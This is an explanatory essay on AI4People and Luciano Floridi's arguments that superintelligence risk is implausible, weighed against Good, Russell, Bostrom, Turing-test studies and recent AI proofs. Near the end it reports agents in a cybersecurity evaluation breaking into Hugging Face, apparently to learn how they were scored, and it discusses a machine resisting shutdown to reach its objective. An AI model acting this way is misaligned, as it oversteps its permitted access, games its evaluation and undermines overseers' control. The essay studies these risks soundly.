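# AI4People's near-term focus and Luciano Floridi's scepticism about superintelligence risk

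## AI4People, Floridi and the fear of superintelligence

AI4People is a European initiative on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Atomium – European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy (Atomium-EISMD), a Brussels organisation, launched it in February 2018. Nine months later, its scientific committee published an ethical framework for what it called a "Good AI Society". Most of the framework concerns effects AI was already having on people or soon would, such as displacing skilled work, informing decisions on parole and credit, and nudging behaviour. The committee's chair, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had by then argued in essays for more than three years that nobody need worry about superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities. His views are at best indirect evidence of what the committee thought, because he wrote those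 essays alone and thirteen people signed the framework.

### The forum and its framework

According to Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People*, the project grew out of a 2017 meeting between Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, Atomium's president, at a summit on the next generation of the internet. Sources differ slightly on when it began. Exeter College, Floridi's college at Oxford, gives November 2017, when Atomium-EISMD planned to settle a working agenda. The project was launched publicly on 20 February 2018 at the European Parliament, before more than fifty delegates from companies and civil society groups. In Atomium-EISMD's account of the launch, *AI4People, Europe’s first global forum on AI ethics*, the organisers said they wanted ethical guidelines that would make good policy easier to design, and did not aim to define new regulations. The founding members, some of them among the largest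 developers of AI, were Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft.

The framework appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* on 26 November 2018. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) describe four opportunities that AI offers society, each paired with a risk, and then set out five ethical principles and twenty recommendations, addressed largely to European policy makers. Alongside overuse and misuse, they count underuse as a danger, because society loses benefits when fear or bad regulation keeps it from using AI. They set aside the question of whether AI will have an impact and ask "by whom, how, where, and when" its impact will be felt.

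Twelve experts sat on the committee, Floridi included. Floridi and colleagues list the others as follows:

- **Law:** Ugo Pagallo (Turin), Burkhard Schafer (Edinburgh) and Peggy Valcke (Leuven).
- **AI and robotics:** Raja Chatila (the French National Center of Scientific Research), Virginia Dignum (Umeå and Delft) and Francesca Rossi (IBM and Padua).
- **Ethics and governance:** Christoph Luetge (Technical University of Munich), Robert Madelin (Oxford) and Effy Vayena (ETH Zurich).
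- **Industry:** Monica Beltrametti (the internet company Naver) and Patrice Chazerand (the trade association Digital Europe).

Josh Cowls of the Oxford Internet Institute served as rapporteur, the person who writes up a committee's work, and is the thirteenth author.

By August 2026, *AI4People* had 3,188 citations in the Scopus database. Its political influence is harder to establish. By Atomium-EISMD's own dates, the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI six months after AI4People's launch and three months before the framework came out, so the framework cannot have been the group's starting point, although Atomium calls it that. AI4People more likely had its influence through shared members. By Atomium's account, many of its scientific members also worked in the expert group, which presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in April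 2019, and those guidelines contributed to the European Union's AI Act.

Floridi was then professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford and director of its Digital Ethics Lab; he has since become founding director of the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. His field, the philosophy of information, is the study of what information is, how it relates to reality, and what moral questions arise in societies that depend on it. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) he grouped Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, who had each displaced humans from a centre they thought they occupied. In his account, Turing displaced them from the centre of the "infosphere", Floridi's word for the world of information processing. Floridi has therefore always taken computers seriously, but he denies that they think.

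### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The fear of superintelligence that Floridi set out to dispel is usually traced to a 1965 text by Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) reproduces the central passage in full.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

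Good's conclusion depends on someone building the first machine, but he gives no argument in this passage that anyone can. He also assumes that each round of improvement will not be much harder than the one before. His condition that the machine be docile raises the question of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. If the machine is not docile, people will have to control something that can outthink them at everything, including the task of controlling it.

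The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. Floridi's essay presents Good's passage as the origin of an "old fear", and readers who know it only from there would not suspect how much Good wanted the machine built.

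Nor was Good the first. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a warning that Turing gave in 1951: a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, and even if they could keep it subservient by switching it off at strategic moments, the species should feel "greatly humbled". Floridi's 2016 essay dates the fear to the 1960s. (In 2022 he wrote "at least to the 1960s", and added the Golem and Frankenstein as its ancestors.)

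Later writers called this idea the "technological singularity", or simply "the Singularity". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit the term to the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their employer, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to be called the Singularity Institute. Floridi plays on the word when he mocks people who expect truly intelligent machines as "Singularitarians".

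### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

For most of fifty years, the risk from superintelligence was a topic for specialists and science fiction. Then three famous men raised it in public within about three months.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He compared its makers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Musk also called for regulatory oversight, but transcripts differ on whose view he was giving. In *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Musk himself is "increasingly inclined to think" that some oversight is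 needed. In the version that Floridi quotes, "scientists" increasingly think so. That version is much easier to attack because it makes a claim about expert consensus rather than giving one businessman's opinion.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December. When a journalist asked about his new communication software, Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Of the three, Hawking came closest to giving a mechanism, which was the one Good had proposed. The machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, maker of the chat program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", though he thought full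 AI would arrive within a few decades.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, came last and was the most measured. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* records that, during a public question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned". He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but he thought their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Musk had by then put $10 million into what Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) describes as "cautious AI research".

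None of the three was an AI researcher. Their remarks were answers to questions and comments at a public event, not worked-out arguments. Floridi quotes all three in his essay, and his reply to them addresses the popular form of the idea.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

A more careful statement, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, came two years later. The principles came out of Beneficial AI, a conference held in early January 2017 at Asilomar in California by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. CSER (2017) described the conference as a sequel to the institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. It brought AI researchers together with people who study existential risk.

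The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. Five concern research, including its funding and the need to avoid a race that cuts corners on safety. Thirteen, under "Ethics and Values", cover subjects such as safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control, and would fit in almost any later code. The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", address the worry expressed by writers from Good to Hawking. Principle 21 calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

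Principle 19 of the Asilomar list, "Capability Caution", is unusual because it contains no prediction. It holds that, since experts do not agree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely could sign that, but it would be much harder for someone who calls superintelligence "utterly implausible", as Floridi had done the year before. AI4People's committee nonetheless used the Asilomar list as one of six sources for its own principles.

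### Floridi's four texts

Floridi argued against the fear of superintelligence in four texts between 2015 and 2022, reusing and expanding the same material. Three of them came out before AI4People existed.

The earliest, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, appeared in the spring of 2015, shortly after Gates's remarks, in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. It divides the debate over "true AI" (a machine that really is intelligent, as opposed to one that performs tasks well) into two churches. Singularitarians believe that true AI is coming, while "AItheists" hold that it cannot exist. Floridi thinks both are wrong. He writes that he had taken the first church for a joke until the support of Gates, Hawking and Musk turned it into "a real concern". He also had a quarrel on the other side with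 John Searle, the American philosopher best known for arguing that computers cannot understand anything. Searle had reviewed Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* and taken him for a believer in true AI, a charge Floridi rebuts in part of the article.

On 25 January 2016, the *Financial Times* published a shorter version for general readers, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016). In it, Floridi leaves out the churches and responds directly to Musk and Hawking. *Should we be afraid of AI?* followed in the online magazine *Aeon* on 9 May 2016.

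Floridi asks the reader to imagine entering a dark room in an unknown building. You might panic about monsters lurking there, or you could turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. The room is the future of AI, the monsters are Good's ultraintelligent machines, and the furniture is the ordinary harm done by badly designed or badly used technology. His first example of such harm is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after sixteen hours, because users had taught it to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust. Floridi wrote that Tay "worked no better than kitchen paper", since it soaked up whatever people said to it. His analogy assumes that we can see far enough into the future of AI to rule out ultraintelligent machines, which principle 19 puts in doubt.

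The essay ends with five tasks, which Floridi (2016) words as things "we should make" AI do or be:

1. AI should be environment-friendly, and help against "concrete evils" such as environmental disasters, financial crises, war, famine and poverty.
2. It should be human-friendly, treating people always as ends and never as mere means, a rule that Floridi takes from Kant.
3. AI's "stupidity" should work for human intelligence. Millions of jobs will change or vanish, and everyone should share the benefits while society bears the costs.
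4. Its predictive power should serve freedom and autonomy, so that marketing, nudging and crime-fighting never undermine human dignity.
5. AI should "make us more human". The serious risk, Floridi adds, is that people might misuse the technology to the detriment of most of humanity and the whole planet.

All five principles concern what people do with AI. None requires anyone to ensure that a system stays under control, because in Floridi's view AI has no mind that could escape it.

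*Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), the last and longest text, appeared in the Italian labour-law journal *Lavoro Diritti Europa*. Its latest dated reference is from June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of it repeats the 2016 *Aeon* essay sentence for sentence, but some of the changes matter. After telling the story of Tay in 2016, Floridi wrote, "This is the state of AI today." In 2022 he extended the sentence with "and for any realistically foreseeable future", which turned a remark about one failed chatbot into a forecast. He also added a comparison of smart machines to an abacus, with an intelligence of zero, and cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as another machine that remains just a machine.

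The list of tasks changed little between 2016 and 2022, except at the end. In 2016 Floridi feared that people might "misuse" smart technologies, and by 2022 he had expanded this to "misuse, overuse, or underuse". Those are the three terms of the AI4People framework, so on this point at least, Floridi brought the vocabulary of the committee he chaired into his own essay.

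## Floridi's argument that true AI is possible but implausible

Floridi holds that true AI is "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible". He rejects both the Singularitarians and the AItheists, two groups he calls churches. He writes far more about the Singularitarians, but he agrees with the AItheists on most substantive points.

### The two churches

In 2015 Floridi ascribed three "dogmas" to the Singularitarians:

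1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its domination.
3. The present generation has a primary responsibility to make sure either that this never happens or that the outcome is benign.

In 2022, Floridi widened the first dogma to say that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". He agrees that it is not impossible, so he accepts the dogma himself under the 2022 wording, and only the 2015 wording is worth arguing about.

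AItheists argue that AI is just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines (Turing's abstract model of what any computer can calculate). Turing machines only manipulate symbols by rule, which they say can never amount to thinking, knowing or being conscious. They conclude that there is no real AI and that nobody need worry about it. Floridi's chief example of an AItheist is Searle. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, notes that Searle's 2014 review covered Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution* together with *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could threaten human existence. Searle attacked both books, although Floridi is himself sceptical of the risk Bostrom describes.

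Floridi objects that what computers supposedly cannot do is, for AItheists, a "conveniently movable target". He also argues that their conclusion does not follow, because a machine with no mind can still transform work, war, privacy and people's idea of themselves. He hardly disputes their premises, however. He says he agrees with much of Searle's AItheism, and in the *Financial Times* he denied that a Turing machine has any understanding, consciousness or intuitions.

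Floridi's middle position is that true AI involves no contradiction but is possible only in the sense that a calculation taking longer than the life of the universe is possible. He is impatient with experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time". If the Terminator were merely a long way off, he writes, we should panic immediately.

That is a surprising concession for a sceptic, since many sceptics argue that the risk is far off. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Floridi seems to agree with Russell, so he has to argue that superintelligence will never arrive, which is much harder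 to defend than the claim that it won't arrive for a long time.

Floridi also quotes Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and then answers the question. If the question is meaningless, "true AI" does not name anything that could be plausible or implausible. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids this problem because it mentions only what the machine can do. Floridi uses "true AI" and "ultraintelligent machine" interchangeably, but several of his arguments work against only one of them.

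### Teapots and horsemen

Floridi's first premise is that when Singularitarians say superintelligence could develop, "could" expresses mere logical possibility. He borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe it does. The possibility of an earthquake in Japan is a reason to act, but the mere logical possibility that you will be the first immortal human is not.

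He treats the conditional version the same way. He fully accepts that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, and even corrects Hawking for saying only "could". But he replies that we would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Floridi thus grants that the second dogma follows from the first, so the argument depends on how likely superintelligence is.

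For a catastrophe, even a small likelihood matters. The usual measure of a risk, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) put it in a review of the existential-risk literature, is the amount of loss times the probability of its occurring. Take an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive:

| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

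Superintelligence would deserve more attention than almost anything else at the top of the table, but less than a dangerous road junction at the bottom. Floridi's phrase "utterly implausible" could describe either of the lower rows, and he never gives a figure.

Floridi tells people who say "better safe than sorry" that by the same logic they should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies an arbitrary probability by 8 billion people. Bareis and colleagues suspect that much of the literature does something similar. They found one author putting the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%, and another arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. They think such numbers make their authors seem more precise and authoritative than the evidence justifies. They have a point, because there are no past cases of superintelligence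 to count. But Bostrom is also right, in a reply Simeone quotes, that refusing to give probabilities only hides the problem. "Never" is itself a probability estimate, very close to zero, and Floridi does not show how he arrived at it.

Superintelligence is more plausible than the teapot. In his 2016 *Aeon* essay *Now it’s time to prepare for the Machinocene*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price observes that human-level intelligence already exists in biological hardware and that AI's commercial value is driving huge investment. Nobody has ever seen a teapot in orbit beyond Earth, and no industry is trying to put one there. Superintelligence is still more speculative than an earthquake, though, because seismologists know how earthquakes happen.

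### Turkeys and the sigmoid curve

Floridi says that Singularitarians turn to maths when their other arguments fail, and that their favourite example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He responds with a parody from *The Economist*. The average American turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 in 2014. If that trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Floridi points out that growth that looks exponential is often sigmoid, meaning that it starts fast, then slows and stops.

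Floridi was criticising arguments that people actually made. A 2016 reply to him in The Next Web appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and to common sense, and called him a Mickey Mouse philosopher.

The curve that Floridi prints is the logistic function:

$$f(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed of growth, and $t_0$ is the moment when growth has reached half the ceiling. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

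$$f(t) \approx \left(L e^{-k t_0}\right) e^{kt},$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. Early measurements reveal $k$ and the quantity in brackets, but they cannot separate $L$ from $t_0$. Suppose something doubles every two years. A second curve with a ceiling a thousand times higher, and a midpoint about twenty years later, would look the same at the start. The logistic curve falls short of the pure exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so at 1% of the ceiling the two differ by 1%, which few real measurements could detect.

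Floridi is therefore right that an exponential trend does not prove endless growth. But a sigmoid curve supports his conclusion only if it levels off below human intelligence, and he has not said where the ceiling is. We know something about the ceiling on a turkey's size, because its legs have to support its weight. What little we know about the ceiling on intelligence suggests that it is high. Price notes that the human brain has to fit through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and machines face neither limit.

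The philosopher David Thorstad has a better version of the argument, which Bareis and colleagues discuss, because he gives reasons to expect a ceiling. He points to the slowing of Moore's Law, falling research productivity, and transistors that become harder to make as they shrink. He says that extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence. But he is arguing against growth that continues until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Even if he is right, machines could still rise well above the human level.

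El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thought the levelling-off had already begun. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models neared full marks, and this sigmoid is very little evidence about AI progress in general.

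Bareis and colleagues make a complaint that is harder to answer. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, data, money or politics on which AI depends. Most assumed that capabilities would keep rising, though extending a trend indefinitely can give absurd results. Their search dates from September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place. Their review is therefore a deserved criticism of the journal literature more than a test of whether capabilities would keep rising.

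### Building what nobody understands

Floridi's argument depends most on its third premise. He says we have "no idea how we might begin" to engineer true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains and intelligence. In 2022 he argued that machine intelligence cannot grow by degrees from the level of his abacus, because adding zeros together only ever gives zero. He also says that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, a line he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus.

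But engineers can build things without a theory of how they work. Even El Louadi, who agrees with Floridi about the risk, describes today's models as the product of an automatic process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and says that each number's contribution is largely uninterpretable. Nobody designed the resulting abilities one by one. Evolution involves no understanding either, yet it produced human intelligence. Our ignorance of intelligence is therefore weak evidence that we will not build it, and a fairly good reason to worry about what we do build.

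Floridi can reply that these systems act successfully without being intelligent, which is his general thesis about AI. This saves the premise, but if no ability counts as a sign of intelligence, then the absence of true AI places no limit on what machines can do, and Good's machine could be built without being intelligent in Floridi's sense. Bareis and colleagues criticise risk papers for assuming that better performance will somehow turn into consciousness, and Floridi would surely agree. But the risk does not depend on consciousness. In Stuart Russell's version, a machine resists being switched off only because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

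Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that true AI should be taken seriously because people had once wrongly thought flying machines impossible. He replied that the same argument could prove anything, including that we could be immortal. His logic is correct, but the colleague could have made the more modest point that experts who say "never" have a poor record. Floridi himself cites failed predictions against the other side, such as Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Immortality also differs from flight and true AI, because birds were evidence that flight was possible and people are evidence that matter can be intelligent, but we have no example of an immortal person.

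In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives an example of such a "never" proving wrong. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, though it took another nine years to build a reactor. Russell was dismayed when a panel of AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He says that betting against human ingenuity does not protect us from catastrophe. The cancer comparison partly counts against him, since decades of ingenuity had produced no general cure when he wrote. But Floridi's argument requires AI researchers never to succeed, while Russell's requires only a decent chance that they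 will.

Floridi says that nothing in our "current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" points towards intelligent machines, and his argument depends heavily on the word "foreseeable". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that two other sceptics, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, show at most that general AI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, which leaves open what other techniques might do. Floridi's premise is also a practical one, so it can go out of date.

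### The aubergine bet

Floridi did bet on one prediction. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI thought a computer would come close to passing the Turing test within five years. In the test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program did, so he won the bet. In 2022 Floridi wrote that there was still "no sign of a real winner" and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s.

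That changed within three years. In an experiment first reported in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side, and then had to pick the human. Some of the language models received only a plain instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus some background information. Others also received a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Over 1,023 games, the judges took the machine for the human this often:

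| System | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The result held in a longer, fifteen-minute test, in which judges picked GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

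The result also held in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which makes up far less of the training data than English. They let the model write its own role instructions. Games had no time limit and ran from 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is no better than guessing. But they also mention other versions of the test with different results, and an earlier one among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

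None of this proves Floridi wrong about true AI, because he had always called the test a necessary but insufficient condition. He compares it to a driving test. If Alice fails, she is not a safe driver, but she may be unsafe even if she passes. However, he can no longer cite every machine's failure to clear this "very low bar" as evidence, because several have now cleared it.

The results also make it doubtful that passing the test is necessary for intelligence. GPT-4.5 did badly with plain instructions and well with a persona, and a few lines about slang surely did not make it intelligent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Judges tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games, and one of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something, so an ultraintelligent machine might well fail because it knew too much.

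### Theorems and AI research in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of Floridi's premises than small talk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) describes in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

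These proofs count most strongly against the third premise. Floridi said that smart machines succeed because memory, in the form of algorithms and immense datasets, outperforms intelligence. But no dataset contained a construction that nobody had yet invented. Engineers built a machine that solves problems the best human specialists could not, without the theory of intelligence that Floridi thought they lacked. The proofs also count against the second premise, because in at least one intellectual activity the limit is above the level that people had reached.

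On the first premise, Floridi said he would take "could" seriously if someone showed him something in computer science that made ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible". This evidence meets that standard for a machine that fits Good's definition, but it doesn't show that such a machine is near. Mathematics is unusually easy to train for because a computer can check a proof automatically, and Good's machine would also have to excel at politics, philosophy and every other field where answers can't be checked this way. The proofs also don't show whether the machine understands them, so Floridi can still deny that it is true AI.

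Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that excel at designing better machines. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote that no model had ever shown sustained self-improvement and that human researchers had originated every major advance in architecture since 2023. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. El Louadi's picture of research that humans direct at every stage is therefore out of date. But the share of work led by Claude does not measure speed, and 26% under supervision is far from a machine that redesigns itself. Floridi's sigmoid also applies here, because the share cannot exceed 100% and two estimates six months apart do not show where it will level off.

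## Floridi's claim that people are the danger and superintelligence a distraction

Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that AI systems act successfully while understanding nothing, so a program that proves a theorem without understanding it does not contradict his account. He concludes that people are the danger, and that fear of superintelligence distracts them from the harm they can do with the machines they already have.

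### Dishwashers and Go

Floridi uses "agency" to mean the capacity to complete a task successfully. People have long assumed that acting well and on purpose requires some understanding; in his example, even a sheepdog has to grasp the point of rounding up sheep. In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a 2026 interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, he says AI has broken this assumption. He calls the result a "divorce" between completing a task and the intelligence a person would need to complete it.

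Floridi says that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best player at the board game Go, differs from a human player as a dishwasher differs from a person washing dishes. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. Floridi attributes AlphaGo's victory entirely to a store of some 30 million moves and to practice against itself over thousands of games. He compares the program playing itself to a pair of knives that sharpen each other.

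In 2022 he added AlphaZero, a later program that learned from the rules alone and played better than any human or other software. This fits his explanation badly, because if a program with no human games to copy plays better than one with 30 million moves, the database was not what mattered most. The games AlphaZero played against itself were a kind of dataset, but AlphaZero had to produce them. This weakens his claim that such machines win because memory outperforms intelligence, but not his main thesis, since none of it shows that either program understands Go.

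Floridi explains the success of mindless machines partly by "enveloping", which means reshaping surroundings so that unintelligent machines can succeed in them. He took the word from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. To wash dishes, for example, engineers build a box with racks and water jets where a very simple machine can do the job, rather than a robot that scrubs at a sink. Floridi thinks people have been doing this to the whole world, filling it with sensors, applications and data until software can replace people without understanding anything. He told ISSNAF that people are adapting the world to AI when they could have tried to make AI "intelligent enough to fit the world".

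Enveloping explains warehouse robots well, but it is less convincing for language models, which learned from text that people wrote for one another and that nobody had simplified for a machine. Floridi could reply that putting all that text online was the enveloping, but an envelope that large does little to limit what the machine can affect. A dishwasher's box limits what it can touch, so the worst it can do is flood the kitchen. Once banks and power grids run on software, a program can damage them without understanding what they are.

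### From mindless machines to human misuse

Floridi takes only about two sentences to conclude from the dishwasher comparison that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". He argues, as in his 2016 essay, that the serious risk is human misuse. He calls the problem H.A.L., or "humanity at large", a pun on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

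1. AI systems complete tasks without understanding, intentions or consciousness.
2. A machine without a mind has no ends of its own, so it cannot turn against anyone.
3. The serious risk is therefore that people misuse the technology.
4. Any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded.

Floridi leaves the second step unstated, but he needs something like it to get from the first to the third, and his own favourite example shows what is wrong with it. He says that his phone plays chess incomparably better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot. The phone picks moves that lead towards positions its programmers have defined as a win, and this includes blocking his attempts to prevent one. So a machine can successfully work against a person who is trying to stop it without understanding or wanting anything. Losing a chess game hurts nobody, but the phone is harmless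 because its task is narrow, not because it lacks a mind.

Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that it will competently pursue a slightly wrong goal that people gave it, not that it will turn evil. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. The machine does this without malice, and it need not understand people in Floridi's sense.

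A real case, on a much smaller scale, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense of a person using a tool for a bad purpose. Judging by METR's finding, the agents seem to have been pursuing a good result by means their makers did not want, rather than rebelling. The incident was far from an apocalypse, and it offers little evidence about whether a system could ever do such a thing on a scale that threatened humanity.

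Floridi can still save his third step by defining "misuse" more broadly. OpenAI built the agents and ran the evaluation, so one might say it misused its own technology through carelessness. Then the third step is true, but the fourth no longer follows from it. If careless design counts as misuse, a company that built Good's machine and lost control of it would also have misused its technology, and the resulting apocalypse would be the fault of humanity at large. Floridi would therefore have to use "misuse" in a broad sense to cover what happened in July and in a narrow sense to dismiss the apocalypse.

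### Dignum on who grants the access

Virginia Dignum, who sat on AI4People's committee with Floridi, holds a more careful version of the view that people are the problem. In September 2026, journalists from at least five countries asked her about AI "taking control", and she published her answers on her blog, Thinking in Public, as *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026). The full title adds that handing control to companies without accountability might kill us all.

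Dignum mainly argues that hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement require computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. She therefore calls deploying agents with broad permissions and no oversight "a governance failure, not an emergent property of the technology". She says agents optimise for a goal rather than escape, and follow it blindly if nobody has set limits on how they may reach it. Her example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family.

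Dignum accepts that a system with no will of its own can do damage because its goal was badly specified, a possibility that Floridi's argument leaves out. Of the triggers people usually name, she calls a legitimate task that runs out of control "the realistic one". Automated trading already produced the flash crash of 2010, and she thinks a payment system, a power grid or a supply chain run by unsupervised agents could fail in the same way.

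Stuart Russell also tells the Midas story in *Human Compatible*, but he draws a gloomier lesson from it because he thinks people cannot state everything they want completely and correctly. Dignum is more confident, saying in Thinking in Public that researchers on autonomous agents have understood and addressed this kind of design failure for thirty years. She compares the remedy to a speed limit, since we can build cars that reach 300 km/h and still enforce a limit of 30 km/h in front of a school.

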